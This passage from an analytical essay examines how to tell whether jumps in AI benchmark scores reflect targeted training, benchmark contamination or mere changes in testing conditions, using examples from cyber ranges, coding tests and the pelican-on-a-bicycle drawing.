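A general trend helps show how large a jump in a domain score must be to need a special explanation, but it can't show what caused the jump. If a model's general ability is 6 points ahead of its trend, a domain score that is also 6 points ahead is no evidence of targeted training.

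### Subtracting the gains of a rival

A domain can rise faster than general ability at every lab at once, perhaps because better training material has become public. Comparing the new version with a rival's new version helps to allow for this. In an invented example:

| | Gain in the domain | Gain in general ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's new version | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| The rival's new version | 8 | 7 | 1 |
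| Excess | | | **4** |

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Subtracting the general gain removes improvement shared by all domains, and subtracting the rival's remaining 1 point removes improvement in this domain shared by all labs' models.

The 4 points measure the effect of the lab's targeted training only if, without it, both labs' domain scores would have moved in parallel relative to their general ability. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but earlier versions offer a partial check. If the lab had already been gaining 2 points more per version than the rival, half of the excess continues an old pattern. (That pattern may itself come from years of targeting, but then the new version isn't where it began.)

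It also helps that both labs gained 7 points in general ability. Suppose a domain score normally rises by 1.5 points for every general point. A lab that gains 10 general points will then gain 15 in the domain, 5 more than its general gain, while a lab that gains 4 will gain 6, only 2 more. The comparison would show an excess of 3 points for the first lab even if neither lab targeted the domain. The scaling of Epoch AI's domain indices reduces this problem, but raw benchmark scores don't have that adjustment.

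Noise is a bigger problem. The excess combines eight scores, because it uses a domain score and a general score for the old and new versions of two labs' models. If every score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the excess is √8 × 1.5, or about 4.2 points, which is larger than an excess of 4. In practice, the errors partly cancel if all the models were run on the same tests, and averaging over several rivals reduces the error further. Even so, an excess of 4 points is hard to interpret without an error estimate.

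A rival also stops being a good control when it adopts the same training. If 3 of the rival's 8 domain points came from its own targeted training, the lab's training added 7 points instead of 4. Like a residual, the comparison measures only the lab's targeting relative to others. This matters because labs copy successful methods quickly, as the spread of reasoning models showed.

The argument over Mythos Preview was partly about the choice of control group. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found a break in Anthropic's trend but no acceleration across the industry. Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful, and *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that one of the converted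 scores doesn't match the public figure. thezvi prefers to compare Claude with Claude, because the weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' scores on the index should lower Mythos Preview's too. That is a good reason to compare Claude models with each other when looking for a change at Anthropic, but a comparison with rivals is still needed to show whether everyone else gained just as much in the same months.

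METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5.1 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In findings that Anthropic published, METR described the model's performance as markedly better than that of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 scored only about 1 point above Opus 5 on the AECI, and it remained below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. Such an uneven gain can suggest targeted training. METR considered it plausible that the models' training had been optimised for tasks like the speedrun, though a single task can't support a much stronger conclusion.

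### What else changes between versions

A new version may score higher simply because it is larger. thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to size, since Anthropic had worked out how to train a useful model in a class above Opus. The next Opus model supports this, since thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it landed almost exactly on the old trend line. So did Opus 4.8. Then Opus 5 became the first Opus-class model above the trend, and Anthropic could not distinguish its score from that of Mythos 5. Moving to a larger class may explain Mythos Preview's jump, but a model can evidently rise above the trend without doing so. Comparing versions within a size class avoids this confusion but leaves fewer versions to compare.

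The base model may be new as well. Developers sometimes continue training the last version's base model and sometimes pretrain a new one from scratch, often without announcing which. A new base model is trained on different text and may have a different architecture. If that text includes more write-ups of security flaws, the cybersecurity score may rise even though the developer wasn't trying to raise it.

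Developers also choose which models the public sees. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentions two models it has no plans to release. Suppose a lab trains three equally promising candidates whose domain scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and releases the one that scores highest. On average, the released model will score about 1.7 points above what the lab's training normally produces.

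Labs also choose when to release a model. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was already as capable as the announced one, plotting the model at the earlier date would have increased its lead over the trend from 5.8 points to about 7.4.

A score can also jump because the earlier version scored unusually low. If a developer held back ability in the domain for one version, as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.7, but not for the next, the score would rebound without targeted training.

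Some scores exaggerate the size of a change in ability. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Opus 5 produced 99, though Anthropic says Opus 5 had no targeted cyber training. The average number of flags (out of 16) rose much less, from 5.56 to 10.14 with prompts to continue. A complete exploit requires success at every stage, so a moderate gain in ability can multiply the number of complete exploits. thezvi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's example of an AI whose IQ rises by one point a year. If every task on a test required an IQ of 120, the AI's score would go from 0% to 100% all at once.

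Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, also complicates the history. A smaller model can acquire a skill that its developer trained into a larger one, and its score would then jump as though it had received targeted training of its own. Labs often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues think it possible that even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among Mythos Preview's training data, without naming the models. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Opus 4.7 was distilled from Mythos. If it was, its return to the old line is weak evidence of where the Opus series would have been without Mythos.

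### Two checkpoints of one base model

Most of these problems disappear if testers can compare two checkpoints from the same training run. The checkpoints share the same size, architecture and pretraining data, and the comparison doesn't depend on what the developer chose to release or when. Suppose a model gains 6 points in cybersecurity and 1 in general ability during a single stage of reinforcement learning. Something in that stage must have caused the difference, provided that the testers ran both checkpoints the same way and the difference is larger than the noise. With two releases, the same gains could come from a new or larger base model, or from several stages of training at once.

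The best versions to compare are those from immediately before and after a single stage of post-training. A base model often can't follow a test's instructions or use its tools properly, so comparing it with the finished product would credit other training with gains that came from learning these basic skills. Even the best comparison identifies only the stage that produced the gain. If that stage mixed security exercises with programming problems, the scores can't show which caused the gain or why the developer included them.

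Outsiders rarely get such a pair. Anthropic saves snapshots throughout training, and says that the evaluations in its Mythos Preview system card use the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran its AI research evaluations on an earlier snapshot that it judged representative. An outsider who compares published scores should check which snapshot each score comes from.

### Jumps that fade

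In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt learned more from suspicious jumps in school test scores by combining them with a different kind of evidence. They were looking for teachers and administrators who cheated on standardised tests in Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000, and they had each pupil's answer to every question.

Their first indicator was an unusual gain that later faded. They ranked every classroom by its average gain on a scale from 0 to 1, ranked the same pupils' gains again the following year, and calculated:

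score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

The formula gives 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71 for a class with a rank of 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next, but only 1.15 for a class whose rank falls from 0.95 to an ordinary 0.50. A talented teacher's class therefore looks less suspicious, because the pupils keep more of what they have learned.

Jacob and Levitt's other indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers. They looked for improbable blocks of identical answers, unusually similar answers across the class, and similarity concentrated on a few questions. They also looked for classes that missed easy questions and got hard ones right more often than pupils elsewhere with the same total score.

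In honest classrooms, the two indicators were almost unrelated. If each appeared independently in 5% of honest classrooms, both would appear in only 0.25%, so finding both is much stronger evidence of cheating than finding only one. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year. When they retested some classes under controlled conditions, scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected, while the others kept their gains.

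Pairing evidence also works well for AI models. A jump between versions is more suspicious if the new version also solves hard questions from an old benchmark while failing easier ones of the same kind. The second sign adds evidence only if its innocent explanation differs from the first's. If a change in test software could explain both, they count as one sign.

The fading of gains carries over less well from classrooms to AI models. Chicago's pupils took a new test each year, usually with a different teacher, whereas a developer may reuse the same training data for its next version. A model that has learned leaked answers can therefore keep its high score on the same benchmark through several releases, and the decline would appear only on new questions. Targeted training that builds a real skill should produce lasting gains, as good teaching does. The method is thus better suited to finding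 leaked test items than targeted training in general. It also needs many ordinary cases for comparison. Jacob and Levitt could rank the classrooms of a whole city, while an analyst of AI models may have only eight versions from one developer.

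## Changes in measurement that look like training effects

Comparing a new version of a model with an old one only works if the testers measured both in the same way. Between releases, testers often change their software, raise their budgets or fix mistakes, and any of these can change a score as much as a new round of training would. Because the effects differ between domains, a change in testing can raise a model's maths scores without affecting its medical scores, which is what one would expect if the developer had trained it for maths.

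### Software, hardware and prompts

The harness is the software, tools, prompts and computing budget that a tester uses to run a model. It matters most on agentic tests, where the software carries out the model's commands and returns the results. In a post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reports that switching this software changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

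The computing resources available to a model during a test can also change its score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran the same model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with the same software, varying only the computing resources. The score rose by 6 percentage points between strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits and no limits at all. Up to three times the recommended resources, fewer tasks crashed but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and it solved tasks it couldn't solve before. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the setups are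 known to match.

Some test setups suit one model better than others. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, between its own programming interface and the standard one. If testers used the standard interface for one version of a MiniMax model and the company's own for the next, the second version could appear to have had a lot of extra training.

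Prompts matter less for modern reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, and scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to the ones it measured. Differences in setup are therefore a bigger worry for software engineering and cybersecurity, where many of the tests are agentic.

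### Larger budgets and more attempts

A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reasons, runs commands and reads the results. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it was close to a solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effect of raising the limit and letting models submit more than one answer. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the five benchmarks below. The gains are averages in points.

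| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from the raised limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
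| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

If a tester ran an old version of a model at the usual limits and a new one at the raised limits, the maths score would rise by about 12 points even if the two versions were identical, while the software engineering and medical scores would hardly move. The maths figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Software engineering gained little partly because its usual limit was already high.

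Giving both versions the same token budget helps, but the size of the jump still depends on which budget the tester chooses. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, this is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An analyst could therefore find either a sudden acceleration or an ordinary improvement in the same models, depending on the budget.

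The extra successes from a higher token limit often come late in a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 each on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each, which raises the total cost.

Reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it answers, have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, got two very different scores on OTIS Mock AIME under different settings. Epoch AI also found that Amazon Bedrock, a provider of gpt-oss, did not receive the setting correctly through an intermediary service, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Fixing such a fault could look like an improvement in the model.

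Scoring the best of several attempts raises results too. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. The gain is smaller on a real benchmark, because there are some tasks the model can't solve however often it tries.

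McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised scores by 9.3 points when the model wasn't told whether each answer was right, and by 25.2 points when it was. Even without this feedback, a model got credit for a correct answer that it later replaced with a wrong one. A user who doesn't know the answer would not get the same benefit.

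Published results for a single model can mix counts of challenges solved at least once with average success rates. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one suite at least once, and that its average success rate on another suite, CyScenarioBench, was 59%. Astra's average success rate on the first suite would be lower than 20 out of 22, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that Astra is better at the first kind of task.

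### Safeguards and faulty tests

Developers train models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. Cybersecurity scores therefore depend on whether these safeguards are on. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks but refuses 30% of all tasks at random. It will score 42%. If the developer switches off the safeguards for the next test, the score will rise by 18 points with no change in ability.

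Two versions of the same model may also differ in how permissive they are. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI reserves for approved security users. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results from tests with cyber safeguards disabled and warns that they don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. An analyst shouldn't compare those results with scores from the public versions.

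Faults in the test can move scores in either direction. In Anthropic's early runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Testers may also leave out tasks they can't get to work. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23.

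### Small gains near the maximum

On a nearly saturated benchmark, a large change in ability may add only one percentage point. One way to compare gains at different levels is to use the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 97% to 98% raises the odds from about 32 to 49, or about 1.5 times. The same proportional increase in odds would raise a score of 50% to about 60%.

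The logarithm of the odds turns these equal ratios into equal distances:

ln(0.98 / 0.02) − ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.89 − 3.48 ≈ 0.42

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.41 − 0 = 0.41

The logistic curve behind the ECI uses this scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, either gain corresponds to about 4 ECI points.

Luck could produce a gain from 97% to 98% much more easily than one from 50% to 60%, though the two are about the same size in log-odds. On a test with 198 questions, the first gain takes two more correct answers and the second takes about twenty. The standard error of a single score is about 0.42 in log-odds at 97%, as large as the whole gain, but only 0.14 at 50%.

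Mistakes in the answer key also matter more near the maximum score. Suppose the key is wrong for two of the 198 questions, and a model that answers both correctly is marked wrong on them. A model that scores 192 has then missed four of the other 196 questions, while one that scores 194 has missed only two. On the log-odds scale, that difference is as large as going from 50% to 67%. Saturation is already a problem for cybersecurity tests. AISI reports very wide upper error bars for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its suites.

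### No natural unit of ability

Log-odds are a convenient way to compare score gains, but ability doesn't have to be measured that way. If we replace the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, another standard choice, going from 97% to 98% is equivalent to going from 50% to 57%. If we instead compare the share of failures removed, the same gain cuts failures by a third, which is equivalent to going from 50% to 67%.

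The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every current measure of AI ability. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. According to the essay, the assumed curve determines which gains count as equal, and other curves can fit the data just as well. METR's time horizons have units of time, but the relative size of gains still depends on the scale used. In the essay's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. That step is larger in minutes than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is about 1.3 doublings.

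Changes in the benchmarks can also alter a measured trend. The essay suggests this as an explanation for the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024, which Ho and colleagues attribute to reasoning models. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so steady progress could look faster. The essay calls the evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may well have caused a real acceleration too.

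An analyst looking for targeted training can most safely compare gains between models that started from similar scores on the same benchmark. If two models both start at 50%, and one's successor reaches 60% while the other's reaches 70%, the second gain is larger on any sensible scale. Whether a gain from 50% to 60% is larger than one from 90% to 95% depends on the scale.

### When success requires every step

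Many agentic tests count only complete success. If a task has n steps, and a model completes each with an independent probability p, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. For a task with 32 equally hard steps, where an attempt ends at the first failure, the results are as follows:

| Success rate on each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
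| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy on each step of a long task still almost always fails the task. A further improvement to 98%, a smaller gain in percentage points, lets it succeed about half the time. An observer who sees only whether the model completes the task would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

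Researchers had reported that some abilities appeared abruptly as language models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) pointed out that most of these reports relied on scoring methods that gave no credit for partly correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for getting close on arithmetic problems, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

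Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in scores. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that, even with smoother scoring, performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model's error at predicting text falls below a threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some apparent jumps fade once models have been trained on the kind of question in the test.

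AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The difference between the models looks like a new ability if you count finished attempts, but like a good improvement if you compare average steps. The simple formula predicts that models with these averages would finish about 21% and 46% of the time. Both finished less often than that, perhaps because of bad luck in a small number of runs or because the later steps are harder.

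A token limit can create a threshold of its own. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy

The most striking recent jump of this kind was on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

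These results are compatible with a wide range of differences in ability. Astra's eleven successes in eleven runs would not be very surprising even if its true success rate were 76%, since a model with that rate would do this about 5% of the time. If Sol had about a dozen runs, its true success rate could similarly have been as high as 22%. On an invented task with 30 equally hard steps, a model with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish about 22% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would finish about 74% of the time. The actual gap is probably larger, because this calculation uses the highest plausible rate for Sol and the lowest for Astra. Even so, a moderate improvement on each step could take a model from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

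Tests with finer-grained scores also show a large but less abrupt improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

The conditions on Zero Energy helped determine where the threshold was. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but according to Thesis9, they effectively began in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. Assuming the error affected all three models equally, it doesn't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed, but it may have made the difference between them visible. If none of the models could have broken in from outside,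 a correct setup would have produced no successes and therefore no jump.

More generous conditions might also have hidden the difference, by letting all three models succeed. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The same three models could have all failed, all succeeded or split as they did, depending on how AISI set up the test. AISI plans to separate the two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, in the next version of the range.

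Time and cost still distinguish models that always succeed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The completion rate alone would show no improvement.

### Before calling a jump real

The most useful check is to run the old version again under the new conditions. Ideally, the tester runs both versions under both sets of conditions, as in this invented example:

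| | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 52% |
| New version | 45% | 60% |

The published scores would be 40% for the old version and 60% for the new one, an apparent gain of 20 points. But the new version is only 5 points better under the old conditions and 8 points better under the new ones, so most of the apparent gain comes from the change in test conditions. The difference between 5 and 8 could be noise, or the new version may make better use of the new conditions.

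Testers can't always rerun an old model, because developers withdraw them. An analyst then has to rely on published details, and should check that these match:

- the software, tools, prompts and hardware limits
- the reasoning setting and the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
- the safeguards, and the access the model had at the start
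- the tasks that testers left out, repaired or counted as failures after a crash

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing versions over a wide range of matched budgets to see whether a gap holds at every budget or only at some. For long tasks, the number of steps completed matters as much as the number of successes.

Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product for measuring the best a model can do. A standard harness may disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work with different tools, while a custom one makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. A jump in scores is more convincing if it appears with both.

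Subtracting a model's general gain, as the previous section's comparisons do, doesn't remove these effects, because a larger budget can raise maths scores far more than medical ones. Testing a rival's old and new versions under the same two sets of conditions works better. If the rival's maths score also jumps when the budget rises, the budget is a more likely explanation than a decision by either lab to train for maths.

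## Testing whether the gain is confined to the benchmark

Even under identical test conditions, a jump in score can reflect something narrower than skill in the domain. If a developer trained a model on a benchmark's items, the model should gain a lot on those items, less on close variants, and little on tasks that only share the subject. An analyst can look for this pattern by testing the model on tasks that are increasingly different from the benchmark. The table shows idealised, invented gains for a model whose benchmark score has risen by 20 points.

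| What the developer trained on | Benchmark items | New items of the same kind | Other tasks in the domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own items | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar practice questions | 20 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| The whole domain | 20 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Nothing in particular (general improvement) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Testing a model on new items can reveal memorised answers, and testing it on other tasks in the domain can reveal practice on a single kind of question. Neither test can distinguish training for the whole domain from general improvement, since either would raise scores throughout the domain. A model that passes both tests may still have had a great deal of targeted training.

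### Pelicans on bicycles

The blogger Simon Willison asks every major new language model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes images in code. The results get so much attention that people often ask whether labs train for this drawing. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) says that a lab that did so would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles and see whether those drawings were much worse. He adds that even the best models still drew the pelican badly, and quotes an OpenAI employee's denial that the company optimises for SVG art.

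This check works well for detecting a lab that trains on a single drawing. But a lab that foresaw the check could train on many animals and vehicles, which would improve the other drawings too.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check systematically by combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Each of seven models, all from different labs, drew the 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene each from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings into a judge score.

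Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. That doesn't settle much, because some things are harder to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle drawings. To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression of this form:

judge score = lab + difficulty of the combination + lab's pelican effect + lab's bicycle effect + lab's pelican-on-bicycle effect

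The difficulty term has a separate value for each of the 48 combinations. The last three terms measure how much better a lab does than the average lab on pelicans, on bicycles, and on the two together. If a lab scores 0.1 points above expectation on pelicans and 0.2 on bicycles, its pelican on a bicycle should score 0.3 above expectation, and the last term measures only the gain beyond that 0.3.

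The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none came close to statistical significance (the smallest p-value was 0.25). The bicycle effects ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 (p = 0.11) to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (p = 0.022). The largest effect for the combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12).

Gemini's bicycles were the only result of the 21 with a p-value below 0.05. If no lab had trained for the drawing, we would still expect 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 results below that threshold by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Gemini's result fails the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 21, or about 0.0024, because its p-value is about nine times as large.

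### How large a boost the study could have missed

Castillo reports 95% intervals of about ±0.6 judge points on average. The estimate and p-value for Gemini's bicycles imply a narrower interval of about ±0.23, presumably because that effect is estimated from many drawings. The wide intervals are probably those for the pelican-on-bicycle effects, since there are only three drawings of that combination per lab.

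An interval of 0.6 points either way corresponds to a standard error of about 0.31. From this one can calculate how often the test would detect a real boost of a given size:

| True boost, in judge points | Chance of p < 0.05 | Chance of passing the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 59% |
| 1.5 | over 99% | 97% |

The study is therefore good evidence against a large boost but almost no evidence against a small one. If training on the pelican would have added 1 point, a result with p above 0.05 is about a tenth as likely with that training as without it. If training would have added only 0.3 points, the same result is nearly as likely with it (84%) as without it (95%), so the result barely changes the odds that the lab trained on the pelican.

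The correction for multiple tests also misses more real effects because it sets a stricter threshold. An analyst who decides beforehand to test only the seven pelican-on-bicycle effects can use a threshold of 0.05 / 7 and keep more power. More drawings also increase power, though halving the width of an interval takes four times as many. Castillo spent about $80 on the whole experiment, so a larger one would be affordable.

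Some people also suspected that models had memorised a particular picture, because the pelican always seemed to face right. In Castillo's sample it did so in all 21 drawings, and no other combination was unanimous. He thinks this is unsurprising, since 60% of all the drawings face right and 48 combinations provide many opportunities for a unanimous result by chance. The number of combinations matters less than it seems to, because people had already singled out this one. But herons on bicycles faced right in 19 of 21 drawings, or about 90%, and if that were also the true rate for pelicans, all 21 would face right about 11% of the time. The pelican drawings also didn't share an unusual set of details, whereas every flamingo on a boat came with a sun.

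Willison (2026), in his own post titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, called the work excellent and far more diligent than his own spot checks. Even with more drawings, though, it would miss two kinds of training. A lab that trained on SVG drawings in general, as Google openly does, would improve in all 48 combinations and look like a lab with a better model. And if all seven labs had trained on pelicans, the regression would treat the shared gain as lower difficulty, just as a domain residual hides training that every lab does. Pelicans on bicycles rank low, which makes heavy shared training less likely, but nobody knows how low they would rank without such training.

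### New, private and dated items

One way to test whether a gain is confined to an ordinary benchmark is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new questions modeled on the grade-school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, and looked for models that did worse on it than on GSM8K.

An easier comparison uses release dates, since a model can't have trained on a test that didn't exist yet. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, ran 12 models, from the GPT-3 series to early open models such as LLaMA, on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected. They counted how often a model did better than always giving the most common answer. Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. On tasks with no possibility of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

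Li and Flanigan checked whether newer datasets are simply harder, and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on it. Contamination is also possible when a dataset is released after a model's training data was collected. GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on one such financial dataset, possibly because its creators had already run it through OpenAI's service and OpenAI had then used the material. Li and Flanigan conclude that comparing dates catches most contamination but also raises many false alarms. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

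The creator of Financial Touchstone, a test on companies' annual reports, kept its questions and answers off the public web until publication. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses the test to compare twenty models, and also checks for leaks by comparing models whose training data end at different times. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to check whether scores on one benchmark rise relative to scores on another after the first benchmark's release.

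A gap between old and new items needs a control, because the new items may differ in difficulty. *CoEval* (2026) illustrates this with a model whose training is known. Its researchers made a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, memorise 200 public science questions, and then gave it 100 new ones:

| | Public questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | about 10 points |
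| After memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 points |

Before it was trained on the public questions, the model already scored about 10 points higher on them than on the new ones, so only about 16 points of the final 26-point gap come from memorisation. Its score on the new questions also rose by 21 points, so memorising the answers evidently made it better at answering such questions. Comparing its scores on the public and new questions after training would not reveal that part of the gain.

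An analyst can also test directly for memorization by hiding part of an item that a model couldn't work out from the rest and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three filled in the missing parts correctly much less often for newly generated problems than for existing benchmarks. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because those problems had predictable patterns, so a correct answer is not proof of a leak.

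### Altered and renewed coding tests

Coding benchmarks now provide most of the evidence on current models. According to Epoch AI, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its software engineering tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects they concern. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when the comparison was rerun on two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

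The paper treats these drops as a sign that the models overfit to familiar tasks. They may be, but the altered tasks could also be harder, even for a model that has never seen the originals. The two models lost similar amounts, 13.3 and 15.8 points, which could mean that both trained on such tasks or that the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model known not to have practised the originals would help to decide between these explanations. If it also lost 13 points, the drops would not be evidence of overfitting.

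In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* replaced an earlier set of coding tasks with a new one, and the leading models' scores fell by very different amounts:

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
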